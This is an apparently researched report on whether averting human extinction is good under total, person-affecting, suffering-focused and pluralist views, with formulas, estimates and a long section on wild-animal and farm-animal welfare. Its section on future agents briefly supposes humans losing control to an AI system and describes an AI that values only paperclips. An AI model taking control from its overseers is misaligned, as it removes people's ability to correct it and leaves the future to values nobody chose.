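# Whether Reducing Extinction Risk Is Good Across Moral Views

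## What is compared when extinction is averted

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Philosophers wrote little about its ethics until fairly recently, and began to write more as nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence made it seem possible that humans could cause it. *Extinction risk reduction* is any effort that lowers the probability that humanity dies out, such as tracking asteroids or restricting biological weapons. Most people assume that such efforts are good.

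The obvious reason to avert extinction is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be horrific. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Much of the case for averting extinction therefore rests on how good the future would be with people in it, compared with how good the world would be without them.

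### Parfit's question

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that the future matters most. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) ends by comparing world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, according to a summary in The New York Review of Books. Parfit guessed that most people would see the largest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the death of the last one percent would destroy humanity's entire future.

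That argument depends on the future being good, a premise Parfit (2011) returned to in *On What Matters*. Counting only happiness and suffering, he was inclined to believe that the past had been worth it, but he was more cautious about the future, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". Parfit is no firmer in the third volume, published in 2017 after his death. He hopes that some of our successors might create worlds that would give everyone, even those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the Universe exists, though those worlds would not justify past suffering.

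Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction would be bad at all. Roger Crisp, in *Pessimism about the Future*, imagines an asteroid that would destroy every creature on Earth that can feel and prevent such life from evolving again. Optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good, and agnostics think nobody can tell. Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, without claiming that it is true. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, assumes for most of her paper that early extinction would be enormously bad, but grants that this is controversial. Some moral theories give little or no weight to the happy lives that extinction would prevent, and some people think humans harm other species so much that the world would be better off without us.

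Two histories that differ only in whether humanity dies out have the same past, so the suffering of past centuries does not affect the comparison. Parfit's question about the past is a separate one, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone could agree with Schopenhauer that life should never have arisen on Earth and still think the coming centuries will be good enough to want.

### What dies out

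Crisp's asteroid kills everything that can feel, but most threats to humanity would not. Mogensen's example is an engineered pandemic, which would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals because pathogens spread less easily between genetically distant species. Toby Ord estimates that such pandemics make up a fifth of the total risk this century. After one, the Earth would still have an enormous number of animals, whose lives might be good or bad, and perhaps eventually another civilization. The assumption that human extinction would leave nothing behind is therefore false for many causes of extinction.

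*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, it covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, illustrate the second kind with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible, and lasts thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage came with the takeover. The two kinds of event need separate treatment because, as Greaves points out, people who do not regard early extinction as a great catastrophe will probably still regard a permanent dictatorship as one.

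It is also unclear who counts as humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would feel that humanity had ended. Mogensen describes the reverse case, a future with no human bodies but billions of computer emulations of human minds, which hardly seems like extinction. Where one draws the line determines whether an outcome counts as survival with a poor future or as extinction followed by something of interest. The line matters less for catastrophes in the next century or so, because people will have had little time to change enough to raise the question.

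### The history that replaces extinction

Calling extinction bad means comparing it with some other course of events, and it is not obvious which one. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. The smallest change that would have prevented this might be a slightly less lethal virus, which leaves a few thousand survivors who die out a decade later. Compared with that outcome, the extinction was hardly a loss. Since one can tell a similar story about any extinction, it would seem that none could ever be a great tragedy.

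Mogensen answers with an analogy from the literature on the harm of death. A young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. On the usual account, her death harmed her to the extent that her life would have gone better had she not died then. If she would otherwise have been crippled in the same crash and died a few weeks later, this account implies that the harm was small, which is absurd. The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposes instead imagining that the entire accident never happened, while keeping as much as possible of her life before it unchanged. Mogensen likewise proposes comparing extinction by pandemic with a history in which the pandemic never happens.

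The remedy ignores futures in which the catastrophe happens but does not quite kill everyone, and those may be grim. It also works badly when the cause of extinction has long been part of history, like an illness that spoils many years of a person's life before killing them. Mogensen's example for humanity is climate change, where existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure already commits the world to substantial warming. A history with no warming would revise too much of the actual past, and he does not claim to know exactly how much warming the right comparison should include.

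### Survival, the future and what is left behind

A little notation keeps the comparison straight. Let S be the probability that humanity survives to some chosen date. Let F be the expected value of the future given that it does, and B the expected value of the world that extinction would leave behind. An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected value V of the world from now on is then

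V = S·F + (1 − S)·B

The date can be fairly near. This doesn't require assuming that humanity dies out the day after it, because F already includes the chance of later extinction. That chance greatly affects how much is at stake. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) notes that if extinction risk is high now and stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a very long future, and we lose the grounds for thinking that reducing the risk has enormous value. F and B both count every being whose welfare matters, including animals.

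Now suppose some effort changes S by a small amount ΔS and F by a small amount ΔF. Putting the new figures into the formula and subtracting the old value gives (F − B)·ΔS + S·ΔF + ΔS·ΔF. The last product is tiny when both changes are small, so

ΔV ≈ (F − B)·ΔS + S·ΔF

An effort that also changed the world after extinction would add a term (1 − S)·ΔB, which is zero if B is fixed.

An effort is *pure* risk reduction if it raises S and changes nothing else, so that ΔS is positive and ΔF is zero. Such an effort is good if F is greater than B and bad if F is less than B. The sign of F alone does not determine whether it is good.

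| The case | F | B | F − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish; extinction would leave no sentient life | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| The human future is good; animals alone would do better still | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| The human future is bad; the world without people would be worse | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| The human future is bad; extinction would leave no sentient life | −3 | 0 | −3 |

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets the value of non-survival to zero, which shortens the formula so that the value of the future is roughly S times F. This is equivalent to subtracting B from every outcome, so it changes no comparison. But F then stands for what this report calls F − B, and the paper also assumes that F is positive, which is the point in dispute. The paper uses "survival" more broadly too, to mean avoiding any event that all but guarantees a future of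 near-zero value, so it counts some outcomes in which people live on as non-survival.

The formula multiplies ΔS by the value of an average surviving future, but the futures that a successful effort rescues may not be average. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19 percent of the best feasible one and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a future worth 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The average future is therefore worth 10 percent. Learning that one's own effort prevented a catastrophe would raise the probability of the badly run world to 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 percent, and lower the expected value of the rescued future to 1.9 percent. In Forethought's model this makes the effort about five times less valuable. If B is not zero, the value can be negative. With a B of 5 percent on the same scale, F − B would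 be +5 for the average future and −3.1 for the rescued one. The numbers are illustrative, and Forethought concedes that the correlation between high risk and a poor future could be reversed in some cases.

The example depends on the difference between what an event causes and what it is evidence of, which Greaves works out in detail. She describes a case in which a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and the public later finds out. The discovery ruins everyone's expectations for the future, but the catastrophe was the takeover. Similarly, news that humanity had survived the century would be some evidence that its institutions were sound, but survival would not have made them sound.

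### Three separate claims

"Survival is good" means that the future with people (F) is better in expectation than the world without them (B). Whether an effort to reduce the risk is good depends on both terms of the formula, so survival can be good even when a particular effort is not. Suppose S = 0.8, F = 10 and B = 2, and an effort raises S by one percentage point. The gain from survival is 0.08. If the effort also lowers F from 10 to 9.9, the loss is 0.8 × 0.1, which is also 0.08, so the effort has no net benefit. Similarly, a pessimist about survival could support work that reduces extinction risk if it also improved the surviving future enough.

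The claim that reducing extinction risk is the *best* use of effort is even stronger, because it depends on what else the same effort could do. Forethought accepts that raising S is good but still argues for working on F. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent of what is feasible, raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point. This ratio compares only the size of the two problems. Forethought says that if the case for improving the future fails, it is probably because people can't do much to improve it.

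These claims are about which outcome is better, not about duty. If F were lower than B, the world would go better without people, but it would not follow that anyone may cause their deaths. Mogensen compares only the outcomes and sets aside questions about what anyone may do.

### What counts as better

F and B stand for value, and people disagree about what has value. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, leaving aside what anyone ought to do. Most axiologies give a lot of weight to *welfare*, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, define welfare broadly to include pleasure and pain, more complex values, and the satisfaction of preferences. Philosophers usually suppose that lifetime welfare has a *zero level*, above which a life is worth living and below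 which it is not. That level is hard to find in practice. Most people say in surveys that they are fairly content, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a person may judge a life worth living even though its welfare is below zero.

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. Each added life above the zero level is an improvement, so a long and happy future makes F very large.

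*Person-affecting views* tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people. On these views, adding happy people does not in itself make an outcome better, and the trillions who might live after us do not give F as much weight as they do on the total view.

*Suffering-focused views* prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, either by giving it extra weight or by giving it absolute priority. On these views, F can be negative even if the future holds more happiness than suffering. B can be negative too, because wild animals also suffer.

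*Pluralist views* value things besides welfare, such as knowledge, art, justice, or the survival of humanity for its own sake. On some of these views, extinction would be a loss even if welfare were equal with or without it.

The formula assumes that F and B are numbers that can be subtracted, which is not true on every view in these families. On some person-affecting views, an outcome with extra happy people is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the outcome without them. F − B may then be neither positive, negative, nor zero.

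## The total view and the values of whoever controls the future

On the total view, F is an expected sum of welfare, so it can be positive or negative. Many causes of extinction would leave animals behind, so B may not be zero. Treating it as zero for now simplifies the question to whether F is positive.

The sum depends heavily on how many beings there will be. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several estimates, including some by Greaves and MacAskill. They put the number of future lives at 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth, 10²⁷ if it settles the solar system, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. Because these numbers differ so much, an unlikely future can account for most of the expected number of lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the galaxy would contribute 10²⁷ expected lives, ten trillion times as many as a future certain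 to stay on Earth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore take "a future with humanity" to mean one in which a civilization that began with humans spreads into space, even if its members are no longer biological humans or humans have lost control of it. Whoever controls that expansion will decide how many beings exist and how they live, so the sign of F depends mostly on the values of agents nobody has met. Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate that sign in two ways.

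### Extrapolating from the present

The simpler way is to imagine today's civilization spread across many planets. For every human, there are now three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, and far more wild animals. The average human life seems to be worth living. In one American study that asked people at random moments how they felt, happiness averaged 65 out of 100. About 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living, although experts disagree about some species, such as chickens raised for meat. It is unclear whether wild animals' lives are good on balance, and they may be bad.

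Adding these together requires weights, because a beetle's experiences presumably count for less than a person's. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighted each animal in their model by its number of neurons, the future came out positive, because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of the number of neurons instead, it came out negative, because the square root gives small-brained animals more weight relative to humans, enough for suffering wild animals to outweigh the people. For example, an animal with one ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for one hundredth of a human instead of one ten-thousandth.

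So the sign depended on a choice of weights that nobody knows how to make. Several other inputs could change it back, such as the chance that humans will one day improve the lives of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that the method projects two hundred years of industrial history onto hundreds of millions of years, and that a civilization able to travel between stars would probably be very different from ours. They conclude that extrapolation leaves the sign unclear.

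### What powerful agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other approach starts from the observation that people use technology to get what they want. If future agents have much more powerful technology, their preferences will shape the world more thoroughly than ours do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish *self-regarding* preferences, which concern how things affect the agent, from *other-regarding* preferences, which an agent would keep even if the outcome never affected them. A soldier who wants the enemy dead to take their land has a self-regarding preference, while one who wants them dead out of hatred, with nothing to gain, has an other-regarding one. Powerless beings depend largely on the other-regarding preferences of the powerful.

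The paper then compares the other-regarding preferences of future agents with those we would have after ideal reflection, meaning with much more time, knowledge and clarity of thought. The two sets could be *parallel*, so that future agents value what we would value, *anti-parallel*, so that they value what we would find bad, or *orthogonal*, so that they care about things that leave us indifferent.

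If future agents reflect on morality, they will probably do so under better conditions than ours, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the resulting preferences to be closer to parallel than to anti-parallel. If they do not reflect, perhaps because humans have lost control to an AI system or because values have drifted at random, orthogonal preferences are much more likely than anti-parallel ones, because few of the countless things an agent might want are the exact opposite of what we want. For example, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing lives.

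The asymmetry claim is that future agents will often value what we value and will seldom value what we find bad. The paper also finds some support for this in present-day humans. Most people would prefer others to be happy if this required no sacrifice, and few have a general preference for suffering. Laws commonly forbid hurting people but rarely forbid helping them. In many kinds of society, if 5 percent of people wanted to torment a powerless group and 95 percent objected, fewer than 5 percent would do it.

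The preferences of powerful agents don't directly determine total welfare. These agents will probably look after themselves and one another reasonably well, but they may be a small minority. They might create vast numbers of "sentient tools", such as digital minds that carry out tasks, and be indifferent to how those minds feel. They might also create minds for the sake of their experience, designed for bliss or, if the agents were cruel, for agony. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this second kind of mind would matter most, because resources aimed at producing experience could produce orders of magnitude more of it than resources aimed at getting work done. In humans, for example, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that supports conscious experience.

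A short formula shows how the parts fit together. Suppose future agents spend a share p of their resources on things we would value after reflection, a share a on things we would find bad, and the remaining share o on everything else. Let a unit of deliberate spending produce an amount e of welfare or of suffering. Let a unit of the other spending produce, as a by-product, an amount s of suffering over and above any happiness it produces. Then F has the same sign as

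(p − a)·e − o·s

Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that p is much larger than a and that e is much larger than s. Neither belief requires p itself to be large. They claim that the fairly good futures will contain more net value than the fairly bad ones contain net disvalue, because few people will be trying to make the bad ones bad. They don't claim that most futures will be good, and they accept that most resources may go to things we are indifferent to.

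### Where the forecast can fail

Critics can dispute every term of this formula, but the most serious doubt concerns the last, because there can be a great deal of suffering without anyone wanting it. If, for illustration, p is 4 percent, a is 0.1 percent and o is 95.9 percent, good intentions outweigh bad ones forty to one. F is still negative if neglected tools suffer more than about 4 percent as much, per unit of resources, as minds designed for bliss enjoy (s > 0.04e). The sign of F then depends on how large the gap in efficiency is, and on whether neglected minds would suffer at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal loses more offspring from one fatal injury than it can gain from any single meal. A designed mind need not inherit that imbalance. They also think that agents could avoid most suffering with little loss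 of productivity, so even slight concern would prevent much of it. The objection is therefore strongest against futures whose rulers have no concern at all.

Factory farming is the best evidence on this point, and it supports both sides. On the hopeful side, it exists because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Most people say they care about farm animals, and plant-based or laboratory-grown meat may eventually make the cruelty unnecessary. But indifference was enough to produce it, and world meat consumption per person has been growing for more than fifty years. In *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) says that the suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so that the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. A prediction in 1921 that moral progress would steadily reduce the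 suffering humans inflict on farmed animals would have been badly wrong, and digital minds may be even harder to sympathize with than chickens. This history makes it hard to believe that s will be small by default, but it also gives some reason to think that people will reduce s once doing so requires little sacrifice.

It may also be a mistake to use the same e for good and bad. Many people think a good life requires a combination of things, such as knowledge, freedom, friendship and growth, and not just bliss. Suffering seems to require no such combination. The philosopher Thomas Hurka contrasts a world that contains only mindless pleasure, which is not very good, with one that contains only intense pain, which is terrible. If he is right, agents have to get many things right to create much value, while a single mistake can create a lot of disvalue. This lowers F considerably on complex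 theories of welfare, but much less on hedonism, which holds that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, because bliss is then as simple as agony.

The claim that a is small rests on what most people want, but most people don't always hold power. Laws passed by a kind majority don't protect anyone from a cruel dictator, who might rule for a very long time if he could extend his life or copy his mind. Averting extinction makes such futures more probable, as well as good ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that most of the expected disvalue lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, and for the same reason they expect little from leaving the decision about space to later generations. An agent might also create suffering to extort concessions from someone who cares about preventing it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to be rare because conflict hurts everyone involved.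 This is only partly reassuring, since game theory gives several reasons why rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Some futures could therefore be extremely bad, but these arguments don't establish how probable they are.

Selection might also erode p. Over long periods, the groups that spread fastest will hold the most resources, whatever they value, and altruism may slow a group's spread. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that agents who care about the distant future will see that they need power to influence it, so they will compete as hard as selfish agents do, and selection will favour patience instead of selfishness. But patient agents need not be kind, since the paperclip AI is patient and a sadist could be too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report a plainer objection from Brian Tomasik,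 who writes about reducing suffering. He argues that humane values have only mild control over the world today, and that it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. A world government that halted the competition would end the selection, but the outcome would then depend on whether that government was benevolent.

This objection is somewhat weaker on the total view, because a civilization that wants as much life as possible is doing what the view recommends, provided the lives are good. The danger comes from agents who want to expand and do not care how the resulting lives go.

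Finally, we can trust the judgement of future people without being confident that the future will be good. A patient may trust a doctor to decide better than he would and still expect the illness to get worse. Similarly, future agents may make better choices than we would in their place, and total welfare may still be negative. Their reflection may also start from a biased position, since a surviving civilization will tend to descend from people who thought life worth continuing and spreading. These points are a good reply to anyone who infers the sign of F from moral progress alone. They are a weaker objection to the asymmetry claim, which requires only that agents aim at good things more often than at bad ones.

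Someone could accept all of these doubts and still think F is positive on a total view that gives happiness and suffering equal weight. The doubts lower the estimate of F and widen its range. They matter more if suffering counts for much more than happiness, because then a large surplus of happiness may not outweigh even a modest amount of misery.

### Estimates of how the future divides

Few authors have put numbers on the balance of good and bad, and those who have were measuring different things. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend forty times as many resources on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. The guess is an input to a rough calculation whose assumptions they call wild guesses. The ratio covers only deliberate efforts, not by-products, and does not mean that there are forty good futures for every bad one.

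If happiness and suffering have equal weight, the ratio matters little. A ratio of forty to one leaves a surplus, p − a, equal to 97.5 percent of p, and a more sceptical estimate of ten to one leaves 90 percent. The ratio matters more if suffering has greater weight. In unpublished work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about four to ten times the weight of goods. With ten times the weight and a ratio of ten to one, the deliberate efforts would cancel exactly, and any suffering produced as a by-product would make F negative.

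*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, contains an estimate that good and bad futures each have a probability of 50 percent, based on the poor record of long-range forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, for example, accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. If nobody can forecast the state of the world even a century ahead, then according to the paper, complete ignorance about the next million years may be the reasonable position. With even odds, the expected value of the long-term future falls from about 10²⁸ to zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people the catastrophe would kill.

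Even odds of a good or bad future give an expected value of zero only if the good futures are as good, on average, as the bad ones are bad. The preprint assumes this by making the distribution symmetric around zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject that symmetry because they think agents will put deliberate effort into the good futures. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything known about intentions today remains informative over such long periods.

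MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century, in Forethought's broad sense of survival, above 80 percent. He puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, below 10 percent of the value of the best feasible futures. He and Moorhouse define value through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with even odds of the best feasible future or extinction. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

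Moorhouse and MacAskill give a low figure because they think one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Future people might own digital minds as property, settle for a tiny population, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They model this by treating the value of the future as a product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, which is around 6 or 7 percent of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48.

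The claim is especially plausible on the total view. A galaxy full of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a hundred billion free and happy people living on a restored Earth. The restored Earth would be wonderful by ordinary standards, but it would achieve almost none of the value that was possible.

None of this makes F negative, because the scale again puts extinction at zero and no factor can fall below that. The model therefore measures how far good futures fall short of the best feasible one, and it cannot represent a future worse than extinction. A future worth 5 percent of the best feasible one may still be enormously better than an empty universe. He expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, but this is his own judgement and not a result of the model.

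A simple example with invented numbers can show whether futures worse than extinction could make reducing extinction risk bad overall. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely ways for humanity to survive.

| Futures | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 97 ordinary good futures | +2 | +194 |
| 3 very bad futures | −70 | −210 |
| All 100 | −0.16 on average | −16 |

Humanity would have a 97 percent chance of a good future, and F would still be negative. With B at zero, pure extinction risk reduction would be bad. But changing a single future can make F positive. If one of the three very bad futures were an ordinary good one instead, the average would rise to +0.56. If all three remained but one of the ordinary futures were worth +100, it would rise to +0.82. F therefore depends much less on the typical future than on how probable and how extreme the very good and very bad futures are.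 Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the extremely good futures to outweigh the extremely bad ones because more agents will be aiming for them.

### How large the benefit is

Even if F is positive, counting possible future lives may greatly overstate the benefit of averting extinction. Bostrom considers a future with 10¹⁶ lives, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, and reasons that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that humanity would face the risk of extinction in each of those ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, it would need a risk per century of roughly two in a million or less. Many who stress the importance of existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. Lowering *cumulative* risk, the risk over the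 whole period, by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, sustained by generations over whom people today have little control.

Background risk also lowers the figure, because a humanity saved from one danger still faces all the others. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity completes only four more centuries in expectation. At ten billion lives per century, that gives 4 × 10¹⁰ expected lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's Earthbound estimate.

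Thorstad applies both corrections to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's published estimate for biosecurity. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. Using one of their models, they estimated a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, Thorstad estimates $7,100 to $20,000, and if the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, $35,000 to $100,000. He takes about $100 per year of life as the benchmark for the best global health charities.

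His remaining objection is that the number of people a planet could support is a poor guide to the number who will live there. Most demographers expect the world population to peak this century and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's older illustration assumed ten billion people at a time for five hundred million years, or fifty million billion people in total.

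These corrections reduce the size of F − B but don't normally change its sign. Thorstad takes a broadly total view and counts every additional year of human life as a gain, so he is multiplying a positive quantity by fractions. If the quantity were negative, the same fractions would shrink the harm of survival instead of the benefit. His calculations therefore don't settle whether the future will be good. If we are already confident that it will be, they may show that buying bed nets is a better use of money than reducing extinction risk.

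There is an exception when welfare changes over time. Suppose the world is worth −1 per century for the next four centuries, perhaps because factory farming continues, and +1 for each of the following 9,996. Without any extinction risk, the total is +9,992. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity will probably go extinct before most of the good centuries, and the expected total is about −0.7. This result assumes a roughly constant population, since even a modest chance of settling the galaxy would give the later centuries most of the weight again. But if humanity stays on Earth and the risk stays high, the welfare of the people and animals alive in the next few centuries makes up much of F, so the present is a better guide to F than Brauner and Grosse-Holz supposed.

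## Animals and possible successors, with people and without them

Setting B to zero made the total view easier to apply, but most threats to humanity would leave many animals alive, and something else might eventually take humanity's place. Either could make B a large positive or negative value. Animals also affect F, because a world with people has tens of billions of farmed animals and fewer wild vertebrates than it would otherwise have.

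### What people change

People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to the United Nations count in Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. That total omits some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry. Fish are harder to count, and estimates reported by BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, range from 77 billion to 124 billion farmed fish killed a year. Fewer animals are alive at any one time, because most farmed animals live for much less than a year. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* puts about 23 billion land animals on factory farms at a given moment, about 74 percent of all livestock on land. If people died out, nobody would feed or breed these animals, and nearly all would soon be gone.

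Without people, wild animals would probably become more numerous, at least the larger ones. WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) reported that the populations it monitors shrank by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020, with the steepest fall, 95 percent, in Latin America and the Caribbean. eNCA's *Wildlife populations plunge 73% since 1970* explains that the index tracks trends in the abundance of more than 5,000 species, not the number of individual animals. The figure therefore does not mean that 73 percent of wild animals have disappeared, a common misreading according to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024). If one population of 100 animals loses 90 and another of 10,000 loses none, the simple average of the two declines is 45 percent, but the number of animals has fallen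 by less than 1 percent. Estimates closer to a head count are lower. Mogensen cites a mean decline of 28 percent in the numbers of land vertebrates over forty years, and 22 percent for marine vertebrates.

All of these figures leave out invertebrates, which are most of the animals on Earth. Brian Tomasik's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009) puts the number of insects at about 10¹⁸, more than a hundred million for each person. Human activity has reduced the number of wild vertebrates, but we can infer little from that about the total number of wild animals, which matters a great deal if insects can feel anything.

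### Whether wild lives are worth living

Whether having more wild animals is good depends on how well their lives go. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) defines a net-negative life as one that the individual would rather not have lived, because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. If most wild lives are net-negative, increasing wild populations makes things worse for animals.

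Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that most of them are. People who imagine life in the wild tend to picture adult elephants, tigers or gazelles, which have few predators or at least some years of decent life before one catches them. Most animals are small and die very young. The reason lies in a standard equation for population growth,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

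where N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they would multiply without limits, and K is the largest number that the environment can support. As N approaches K, growth stops, however many young each female produces. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed. Elephants have few young and look after them, so most survive. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs, and nearly all of the young starve or get eaten. Biologists call the bullfrog's approach r-selection, and it is the usual one among invertebrates, fish and amphibians.

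Horta concludes that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature. He considers the objections that many of these animals may not be sentient and that such short lives cannot hold much suffering, but replies that the dead outnumber the survivors by too much for either to matter. An example with invented numbers shows how much his conclusion depends on that ratio. Suppose a pair of frogs leaves 10,000 eggs, of which two survive to breed. If a survivor's life is worth +100 and each early death −0.05, the survivors contribute +200 and the others about −500. If only one in ten of the others could feel anything when it died, the deaths contribute −50 and the total is positive. For the Atlantic cod, Horta's main example, only about one hatchling in a million reaches adulthood. If the survivor's life is again worth +100 and only one in ten of the others is sentient, the deaths would outweigh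 it even if each were one-fortieth as bad as in the frog example. At one-fiftieth, the two would roughly cancel.

Tomasik reaches Horta's conclusion by considering the pain of dying. He would give up several years of his own life to avoid the average death in the wild, and small mammals and birds live only one to three years as adults. Evolution limits how miserable an animal can be for most of its life, because a traumatized animal functions badly, but it doesn't limit the pain of a death the animal can no longer avoid. Tomasik grants that insects may not feel pain, but argues that even a small probability that they do, multiplied by 10¹⁸ insects, implies vast expected suffering. He also grants that this argument is weaker if feeling becomes weaker as nervous systems get smaller. How much weight to give such animals is unsettled, and it also determined whether Brauner and Grosse-Holz's extrapolation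 from the present came out positive or negative.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried in 1995 to derive the answer from evolutionary theory. Enjoyment motivates an animal to do what leads to reproduction, and suffering motivates it to avoid failure, but both use up biological resources. Ng argued that selection favours the largest difference in feeling between success and failure that a fixed budget allows. Since far more animals fail than succeed, he concluded that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the model, and the corrected version no longer supports that conclusion. In their illustration, n animals fail for each one that succeeds, M is the budget per animal, and α measures how much feeling a unit of resources produces. Suffering outweighs enjoyment when

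[(αM + 1)(n + 1)/2]ⁿ⁻¹ > nⁿ

If n = 9, nine animals in ten fail. When αM is 1, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.30 and each failure's suffering is 0.105, or 0.95 for all nine, so enjoyment exceeds suffering. When αM is 4, the enjoyment is 3.22 and the suffering is 1.02 each, or 9.20 in total. The balance shifts toward suffering in species with more intense experiences, and a higher failure rate can raise or lower average welfare depending on the species. *How much do wild animals suffer*, a post about the paper, stresses that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates.

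In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, Veit and Browning (2021) complain that writers such as Horta and Tomasik adopted Ng's premise, and that it persists in the literature despite the correction. They describe the 1995 model as speculative and note that it contained no empirical data. They want researchers to measure the welfare of wild animals with the methods already used on captive ones. According to Wild Animal Initiative, Browning and Veit argue elsewhere that wild lives might be good on balance.

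The correction weakens Ng's derivation more than Horta's argument, which depends only on a high death rate, some sentience at the time of death, and deaths that are painful compared with what came before. Biologists know the death rate fairly well. They know much less about when a larva becomes sentient, and nobody has a good way to compare a few days of feeding with a few minutes of being eaten. Horta and Tomasik have a strong case about animals that become sentient and then die within days, but a much weaker one about long-lived mammals and birds. Nobody knows whether welfare across the whole animal kingdom is positive or negative on balance.

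### Chickens

People also dispute whether broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, have lives that are good or bad overall. Broilers are the most common farmed land animal, and American farms produced nearly nine billion of them in 2007. Mogensen sets out both sides. Some writers on animal welfare say that broilers have the most miserable lives of all farm animals. The birds never see the sun and are so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter, which gives many of them blisters and sores.

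The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk reject the view that broiler chickens' lives are not worth living. They concede that the lives are short and unexciting, but point out that the birds have plenty of food and water, litter to scratch in, and only about a 5 percent chance of dying before slaughter. The low death rate is good evidence against misery that kills, but weaker evidence against chronic pain, since a lame bird with enough food can survive until slaughter. Mogensen suggests that someone who thinks broilers have bad lives could still reasonably think those lives are only barely not worth living, although he adds that nobody is clear about what that phrase means.

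### Many small lives against fewer large ones

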